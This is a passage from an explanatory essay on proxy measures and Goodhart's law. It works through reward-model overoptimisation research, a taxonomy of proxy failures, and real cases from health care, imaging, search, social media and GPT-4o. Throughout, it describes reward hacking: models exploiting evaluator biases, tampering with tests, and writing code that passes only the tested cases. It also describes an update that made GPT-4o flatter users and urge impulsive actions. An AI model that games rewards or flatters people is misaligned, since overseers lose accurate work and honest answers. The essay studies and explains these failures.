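Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating how a model learns the likelihood of each condition from how it uses those likelihoods to choose a prediction. The weights correctly shift the choice towards pneumonia, but they also reduce the benefit of learning.

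For example, suppose the model gives a group of X-rays a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, then learns a feature that splits them into two equal groups with chances of 10 and 30 percent. Under the ordinary loss, this lowers the average loss by 0.032. Under 99-to-1 weights, scaled to average 1, it lowers the loss by only 0.003, because the model's best predictions change only from 96 percent for the whole group to 92 and 98 percent for the two new groups. If pneumonia had all the weight, the model could predict it for everyone, and using the X-rays would not lower the loss at all.

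Learning to tell these patients apart can help the hospital, even though they are all above the 1 percent threshold. A network improves by small steps that build on each other, and a feature that only separates 10 percent from 30 percent today may later help separate a healthy lung from a diseased one. If the measure rewards the early steps less, the model may never reach the later ones.

Multiplying the whole weighted loss by ten would not help because, as Autor and colleagues note, engineers would have to reduce the step size to compensate, and the loss would still reward some discoveries too little compared with others. They acknowledge that weighted training might do better where early learning is very easy, because the weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities.

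The theory assumes that a network forms probabilities first and then adjusts them, which real networks need not do. The experiments cover only two kinds of image and two kinds of network, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed. Autor and colleagues also cite a 2001 conjecture by Charles Elkan that putting costs into training may make little difference compared with putting them into the decision. The evidence therefore suggests that weighting the loss can do harm, but not that it always does.

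### Where the costs can enter

Wiener worried about people putting the wrong purpose into a machine. In the pneumonia experiment the purpose was right, but training on it still produced a model that achieved that purpose less well. This weakens the case for training a machine on the exact measure the organisation will use to judge it.

The hospital still has to specify how bad a missed case is. Autor and colleagues also tested the unweighted model without any adjustment, and it did significantly worse than the weighted model by the hospital's standards. But the hospital can apply the number 99 after training, and if it later decides that a missed case is only 20 times as bad, it can change the number without training a new model.

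The support desk could likewise train a model to give a probability for every possible repair time, rather than a single estimate. The manager could then use the mean and the customer could use the median. Someone still has to choose a training loss that rewards accurate probabilities, but that choice doesn't depend on what a late repair costs.

An organisation that wants to set its own confidence threshold later needs probabilities it can trust, and some kinds of training make them less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces results showing that, after pretraining, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, the match was much worse. The organisation must therefore make sure that training preserves this match.

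It also needs a step between the prediction and the action where someone can weigh how bad each error would be. In a radiology department, the model outputs a probability, and a doctor or a rule then decides what to do. The support assistant that learned to close tickets has no such step, because its training adjusts the probability of the action itself. If the support desk wants the assistant to treat an abandoned customer as worse than a thank-you note, the desk has to build that into the reward or take the final decision away from the assistant.

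## Why does a measure that tracked the goal stop tracking it?

A reward for legal jargon is a poor measure from the start. Other measures agree well with the goal until something searches hard for high scores. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small numerical example with three possible outputs. In support-desk terms, suppose the assistant has three ways of replying to a certain question:

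| Reply | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix, plainly written | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Partial fix | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Wrong advice, very confidently written | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent something irrelevant, such as how confident the reply sounds. Across the assistant's ordinary replies, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A company that checked the proxy on a sample of replies would probably trust it.

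Now suppose the assistant writes n replies and the company sends the one with the highest proxy score, which is called best-of-n sampling. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, meaning a harder search for high scores. The company sends the confident wrong reply whenever it appears at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The figures below are calculated from Gans's numbers but do not appear in his paper.

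| Replies to choose from (n) | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality | Chance that the wrong advice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 | 73% |

Choosing from four replies gives the best results. With 19 or more, the company would do better to send the first reply the assistant writes. But the proxy score rises all the way down the table, so a company that watched only the proxy would think the replies were steadily improving.

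Gans's own version uses reinforcement learning with the KL penalty from preference training, and it follows the same pattern. With his numbers, the best policy's average quality is 0.82 when the penalty β is 0.1, 0.78 at 0.01, and 0.55 at 0.005. As β approaches zero, quality approaches 0.4, because the policy gives the wrong advice almost every time.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

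**Regressional.** Suppose the company tests twenty versions of its assistant on a few hundred tickets each and keeps the version with the highest score. The winner is probably good, but it probably also drew some easy tickets. Choosing a high score means choosing favourable errors along with real quality. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and both average zero, then

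expected goal = proxy score × var(goal) / (var(goal) + var(noise))

where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If the versions differ in true quality as much as the test results vary by luck, a version that scores 6 points above average is really only 3 points above average, in expectation.

Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is mild. The expected goal still rises with the proxy score, so the company should keep the winner but expect less of it than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because the ordinary rules of probability supply the correction. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that it belongs under Goodhart's law, since the name suggests an unexpected failure and this is only the unavoidable result of using an imperfect measure. The doubt seems fair, because under this formula choosing from more replies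 could never have made the assistant worse.

**Extremal.** Here the search reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship. Suppose that with replies of w words, the desk solves

40 + 0.2w − 0.0004w²

percent of problems. Its old replies were 50 to 150 words long, and over that range the success rate rose from 49 to 61 percent. A straight line through those two points predicts 91 percent at 400 words. The true figure is 56 percent, because customers stop reading. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency: the relationship is the same everywhere, but the desk saw too little of it to notice the bend. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes at some boundary. That would happen if the desk's email system cut off everything after the first 500 words.

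**Causal.** The desk may notice that tickets with fast replies usually end up solved. This happens because easy questions are quick to answer and easy to solve. Training the desk's assistant to answer faster doesn't make the questions easier, so the link between speed and success weakens or disappears. The fast replies in last year's records would still belong mostly to solved tickets, because the proxy fails only when someone acts to change it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understands the relationship perfectly. Their example is a windmill builder who relies on a good map of wind speeds, although building many windmills will slow the wind.

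In the **adversarial** variant, someone else with different aims responds to the measure. A firm selling support assistants may learn that the company will compare products by the seven-day rule, and train its product to ask customers to try each fix for eight days before writing back. The company can also create the problem through its own incentives. If it pays staff for each closed ticket, they may split one customer's fault into three tickets. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, which they treat as possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

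The differences matter because a defence against one mechanism may not work against another. Testing on more tickets reduces the role of luck in comparing twenty assistants, but a dishonest supplier's product would pass the seven-day rule no matter how many tickets the company tested it on.

### What happens to qualities the measure leaves out

The proxy for the three replies included true quality, but many measures omit something important. Organisations had this problem long before they trained machines. In a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases from politics, medicine, universities and business. Universities, for instance, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. Kerr partly blamed a fascination with objective criteria and managers' attention to highly visible behaviour.

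The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned this kind of problem into a model in 1991. An employee divides her time between a task that her employer can measure and one that it can't. At the support desk, Maria might spend m hours answering tickets, which the company can count, and u hours helping colleagues with difficult faults, which it can't. Three assumptions drive the result:

- Her personal cost depends only on the total, m + u. It is lowest at 8 hours, since she would rather do some work than none.
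- Both tasks are essential. Let the value to the company be m × u.
- Her pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus b for each hour's worth of tickets.

Without a bonus, Maria works 8 hours and does not mind how she divides them, so she spends four on each task if her manager asks, and the company gets 4 × 4 = 16. With any bonus, however small, she earns b more for each hour she moves from colleagues to tickets, and the move takes no extra effort. She therefore spends the whole day on tickets, and the company gets 10 × 0 = 0 even if the bonus persuades her to work 10 hours. The best bonus is zero, even though the company can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

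Real tasks are rarely such close substitutes. If Maria finds a full day of tickets tedious, a small bonus will shift only some of her time to them, and the bonus may be worth paying. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one employee does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a salary.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a similar result for machines in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's measure includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. If the machine keeps increasing its measure until it settles on one state of the world, every attribute the measure omits ends up at its lowest possible level. They also derive the conditions under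 which people's overall utility then falls without limit.

Suppose the value of the assistant's work is ln(speed) + ln(care), speed and care can total at most 10, and the measure includes only speed.

| Stage | Speed | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Spare resources used up | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Care starts to give way | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Very little care left | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
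| Almost none | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the assistant becomes faster without making anything else worse, so improving the incomplete measure also increases the true value. Once the spare resources run out, each further gain in speed reduces care. Each gain in speed is then worth less than the last, while each loss of care does more harm, so the true value eventually falls below any given level.

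The central point of the comparison with employees holds: if two valuable things compete for the same limited resource, rewarding only one takes resources from the other. In both cases, this competition also matters more than the fact that the measure leaves something out. A measure that ignores spelling does little harm if correct spelling uses none of the assistant's limited resources.

The comparison between an employee and a learning machine fails in what an organisation can do about the problem. Holmström and Milgrom's employer can pay no bonus and still get a day's work, because the employee likes to be useful and follows instructions when she has no reason not to. In reinforcement learning, if every action earns the same reward, training leaves the policy unchanged. A pretrained language model starts with useful habits, and perhaps the closest equivalent to a weak bonus is a KL penalty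 or an early stop, which can preserve some of them.

A machine can also search more than an employee for ways to score well. An employee looks for ways to earn the bonus during working hours and gets tired, while a training run may try millions of replies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine never stops searching. On the other hand, economists argue for weak incentives partly because employees dislike uncertain pay and want compensation for bearing it, and that reason doesn't apply to a machine.

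### Can a proxy be safe from hacking?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues asked whether an imperfect proxy could ever be completely safe. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable but useless, so they set aside such trivial cases.

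Suppose the assistant gives careful answers to a fraction p of software questions and a fraction q of billing questions. The true reward is 3p + 2q, but the company undervalues billing, so its proxy is 3p + q. Both measures rise when one fraction rises and the other stays the same. But if p rises by 0.1 and q falls by 0.2, the proxy rises by 0.1 while the true reward falls by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If the assistant can adjust its probabilities freely, a proxy that is neither trivial nor hackable must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A proxy of 6p + 4q would qualify, since it only doubles the true reward. The rankings must match because each measure increases in some direction through the space of policies, and if the two directions differ at all, some step raises one measure and lowers the other.

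The result assumes that rewards are Markov, as in Abel and colleagues' proof, and that the measure is their expected total over time. It also assumes that the set of policies includes every small adjustment to at least one policy. Keeping the trained model close to its starting point therefore does not avoid the result, because even a small neighbourhood of that point includes every small enough adjustment to it.

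Limiting the assistant to a fixed list of policies can make a proxy unhackable. If the assistant must answer either all or none of each kind of question carefully, only four policies remain. The true reward scores them 5, 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy scores them 4, 3, 1 and 0. Both put the policies in the same order, so it does no harm that the proxy undervalues billing questions. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike has useful proxies that differ from the true reward but cannot be hacked.

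The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take it. In the example, an assistant that can raise p and q together will improve on both measures until it answers every question carefully. The conflict appears only if more of one kind of care means less of the other.

### The rise and fall in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), is the best-known attempt to measure how soon the harm begins in practice. Collecting enough human judgements to follow true quality throughout training would have been very expensive, so the researchers replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.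 They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

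The score starts at zero by definition. The fitted numbers α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

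Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted well, though they say it probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score for the same divergence, but not a higher gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

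They also relate the curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. Regressional error would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which they connect with α. It cannot make the gold score fall, so they attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant, in which the policy produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In other experiments, they saw optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They think their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and caution that stronger models might not follow the same pattern.

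The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth. It measures how far another reward model's scores drift from them, but leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. Real training has both gaps, so the curves could understate the problem. They could also mislead in some other way, because two reward models from the same family may share mistakes that people would not make.

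Later studies found the same rise and fall under other conditions. In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran a similar experiment and made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Overoptimisation appeared with and without the wrong labels. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues examined methods that skip the reward model. Quality still declined as the policy moved further from its starting point, often before training had gone through the data once, so the decline does not require an explicit score for the policy to exploit. Neither study gives an organisation values of α and β for its own reward model.

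### When rare errors are enormous

Since the decline sets in at large distances, keeping the KL divergence small might protect against it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works depends on the proxy's most extreme errors.

Write the proxy score as the goal plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or in symbols, if

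e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every t > 0.

Insurance losses from natural disasters behave roughly like this, with one catastrophe sometimes costing more than all the others together. People's heights do not.

Suppose a policy acts normally except in a small share a of cases, where it produces an output whose score is too high by x. The starting policy would produce that output with only a tiny probability q. The new policy's average score rises by about a × x, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about a × ln(a/q). The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/x², with a light one, where q = e^(−x), for policies whose average score rises by 10.

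| Size of the error (x) | Share of outputs (a) | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with less and less divergence by exploiting rarer and larger errors. No fixed KL penalty is large enough to cancel the gain. Yet the policy behaves as it did before training in 99.999 percent of cases, so its real quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when the score can rise without limit while the policy gets no better at the goal. With the light tail, the same gain needs a divergence of about 10 however extreme the errors, so a small limit on KL divergence allows only a small gain in score.

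They also prove that if the goal and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the expected goal rise without limit. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy works even if it is very inaccurate, because a very high sum of goal and error usually comes from both being high. If only the error has a heavy tail, a very high sum almost always comes from a very large error alone.

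The same contrast appears without any KL penalty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also models a measure as the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. An organisation that kept raising the score it required on such a measure would then select worse results.

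Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the distributions mostly looked normal, though one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so it could have missed strings with much higher scores.

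These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a serious danger for those two reward models. They don't show that the models were safe to optimise, because the reassuring theorem also needs independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent. The three replies at the support desk show what can happen when they aren't. No score there exceeds 0.64, so the errors can't have a heavy tail. But the reply with the largest error is also the worst reply, so harder optimisation still ruins the results.

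The proof also shows only that harmful policies exist at low divergence. Whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds. A bounded reward, such as the single point for a closed ticket, rules out heavy tails. But a bound can remove information that the organisation needs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

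### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

With so many mechanisms in play, a single explanation would be welcome. Wang and colleagues propose one, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It attributes reward hacking to three forces:

- **Compression.** People's aims have many aspects, and an evaluator squeezes them into one score. Very different outputs can then get the same score, as when a valid proof and a fabricated one end in the same correct answer.
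- **Amplification.** Training searches hard for high scores and finds the outputs for which the score is misleading.
- **Co-adaptation.** The policy and its evaluator change in response to each other, and may settle on shared blind spots instead of correcting them.

The hypothesis brings together failures that researchers often study separately. Wang and colleagues group them by what the model exploits. The model may exaggerate surface features such as length or politeness, or skip the reasoning that should have led to its answer. It may also exploit the judge's biases, or tamper with the tests and tools that produce the score. The scheme covers human labellers, AI judges and automatic checks. Verifiable rewards are also compressed. A unit test, for example, passes both a general solution and code that handles only the tested cases.

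The hypothesis is much weaker at prediction. It doesn't quantify compression, so nobody can calculate how much a reward can be compressed before optimising it becomes harmful. The true reward, 3p + 2q, already reduces two kinds of care to one number and still ranks every policy correctly, so compression alone isn't the problem. The harm depends on whether the compressed score changes the order of the policies the model can reach, and the hypothesis offers no way to find that out beforehand.

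Some of the hypothesis's qualitative claims can at least be tested. It implies that a richer evaluator should fail later, and Gao and colleagues did find that larger reward models held up better, but almost any theory on which better proxies work better would predict the same. Wang and colleagues also want to explain why hacking gets worse as models become more capable. The older experiment does not support them on this point, because a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. Still, two sizes of a 2022 model are weak evidence against a claim about much stronger systems, which can attempt hacks that those models could not. A more precise hypothesis would have to specify which abilities matter and how a given increase in them moves the peak.

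### The case for imperfect proxies

Optimising a proxy often helps. Choosing from four replies helped the support desk, the gold score rose before it fell, and OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers even though its reward model was imperfect. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is therefore too strong. A noisy measure can remain a good target if its errors are independent and never enormous.

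*On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent attempts to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy serves an unknown goal from cases where it does harm. The paper treats causality as a central question, which fits the example of the fast replies, where speed predicted success without causing it.

"Moderate pressure" is hard to turn into a number because the safe amount depends on outputs the organisation may never have seen. Suppose the confident wrong reply were ten times rarer, with a probability of 0.002, and the other two replies shared the remaining probability equally. The best number of replies to choose from would then be eight instead of four, and quality would not fall below its starting level until the company chose from 180 replies instead of 19. The company has to find the bad reply to know which case it is in. If it read 300 of the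 assistant's ordinary replies, it would very probably see the bad reply at least once in the original case, but it would have a 55 percent chance of missing it in the rarer case.

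## What has happened when organisations relied on proxies?

Real organisations have had the same trouble as the imaginary support desk. Between 2012 and 2026, researchers and companies described proxies that failed in health care, medical imaging, web search, social media and language models.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The places are expensive, and the goal is to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Health systems used need as a proxy for benefit, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. To find these patients, many used a commercial algorithm that predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which made cost a proxy for need.

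Outsiders can rarely check such algorithms, because companies own them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They also had the patients' medical records, so they could check whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. An accurate forecast of cost was enough to produce this gap, because Black patients had less access to care and health systems therefore spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12 percent more.

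Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those whom the hospital selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the gap by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5 percent. A head count would have missed the problem, because Black patients were only about 12 percent of the sample and the algorithm therefore already seemed to favour them.

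The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* reports 48,772 extra chronic conditions among Black patients. Optum and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The number of extra conditions fell by 84 percent, to fewer than 8,000, as KFF Health News' *Racial bias in hospitals* reports. This was a test on existing data, so it does not show how many more Black patients later got a place.

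New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In another report there, Optum called the study's conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide the choice of patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. Doctors at the hospital considered everyone who scored above the 55th percentile. But Black patients made up 18.2 percent of the people in the programme, only slightly more than their share of those selected automatically, so the doctors seem to have closed little of the gap.

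### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

A model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays should work at any hospital, but developers usually test it on held-back X-rays from the same hospitals as the training images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined how well such a test predicts performance at other hospitals. Theirs was a research model, and no hospital was using it on patients.

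The model's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. After training on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. Its AUC fell to 0.815 on images from a third source, a network of hospitals in Indiana.

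The model also did worse on each of its own hospitals separately, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It did best when the images were mixed because the hospital was a clue to whether an image was labelled as pneumonia. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH ones. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

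A separate model correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two places. The metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right was one clue, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia model used this clue, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals:

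| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to score on images from Indiana. When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the two scores were almost equal. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

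Pooling the hospitals' data did not ruin the original model, which scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for models trained on one hospital each, although the small number of cases makes that comparison uncertain too. The harm was that the figure of 0.931 could have led a hospital to trust the model far more than it deserved. Giving missed cases more weight in the loss, as in the experiments by Autor and colleagues, would not have removed the clue.

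Zech and colleagues recommend testing on images from a variety of hospitals. Such a test may not catch a model that relies on a clue found at every hospital. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to spot the tube. It would then do well on old images from any hospital but miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

### Worse search results, more searches

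Microsoft wanted people who used its search engine, Bing, to find what they needed and come back. Its executives tracked Bing's share of all web searches and its revenue per search. Bing's engineers tested changes in controlled experiments, or A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and others the old one. Two natural measures for such a test were the number of different queries per user and revenue per user.

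*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per user rose by more than 30 percent because the advertisements looked more useful beside the bad results. The engineers knew that the results were worse because they had found the bug, but if a deliberate redesign had produced the same numbers, someone might have judged it a success.

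The team broke the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. If bad results raise the queries per session to 2.3 and cut sessions to 9.6, the user makes about 22 queries, 10 percent more than before, even though they have started to return less often.

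The number of users cannot help to judge an experiment, because the design fixes the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a low number may mean that people found the answer quickly or gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure, reasoning that satisfied people return more often.

Running an experiment for longer makes most measures more precise, but it hardly reduced the margin of error for the new measure, sessions per user. The team had to put more users into each experiment instead. Slow effects also made short tests risky. Three months after another bug gave people a very bad experience, their behaviour had still not fully recovered.

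Amazon had a similar problem with pop-up advertisements, which won its A/B tests because they raised revenue immediately. Greg Linden (2012) recalls that they stayed up for months, until the company could show that they were hurting both revenue and customers' happiness in the long run.

Bing continued to use revenue. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a later book by Kohavi and colleagues, describes a combined measure that weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other signs of users' experience. In one experiment the chapter cites, revenue rose dramatically without a significant decline in those signs, so a rise in revenue could still be a good result.

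### Ranking tweets by engagement

Social media companies want people to find their feeds worth reading, but most users never say whether they do. The companies therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning what a user is likely to do with a post. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, sharing and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

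Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which group each came from.

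The table gives the average difference between the two sets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings of the newest tweets varied.

| Users' ratings | Twitter's ranking compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
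| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

Users liked the tweets ranked by engagement very slightly more overall than the newest tweets, so engagement had some value as a proxy. But they liked the political tweets it selected less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the newest tweets first. The study did not record clicks, so it doesn't show whether the individual tweets that people disliked were the ones that held their attention.

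Milli and colleagues could only simulate a different ranking. They took the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated and kept the ten the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. What people say they want is therefore a proxy too, at least if the feed is meant to help political opponents understand each other. A second simulation broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

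A field experiment gives some reason for caution about the harm. Guess and colleagues (2023) changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked people's feeds, and found no significant effect on their hostility towards political opponents over up to three months. The experiment could not detect one slower effect. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write more of them, which would change everyone's feeds, including those of the comparison group.

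The audit describes Twitter in early 2023, before it became X, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Its criticism of engagement as a target still applied widely when Milli and colleagues revised the paper. They say engagement remained the main target for ranking because platforms rarely observe stated preferences, such as survey answers or clicks on "Do not recommend".

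### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's answers to be correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's published principles. It trained the model on several reward signals, each with its own weight. For an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

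OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial when considered alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

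| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two engineers might each propose a change that raises the weight by 0.1. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, so each passes its tests. Together they put the flattering reply ahead, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI had a chance to find the gap before the launch. Its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured flattery. The company launched the model because it gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' unease.

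OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered people more. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. Its account gives no figure for the increase in flattery, so its size is unknown outside the company. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Amazon's pop-ups had won their tests largely because of a similar focus on short-term results.

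OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process and to give more weight to people who try the model by hand. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests looked good, reversing the decision it had made in April.

### Goblins

ChatGPT users could once choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI wanted to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. During training, OpenAI used a reward signal meant to encourage this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the signal also encouraged the model to mention goblins.

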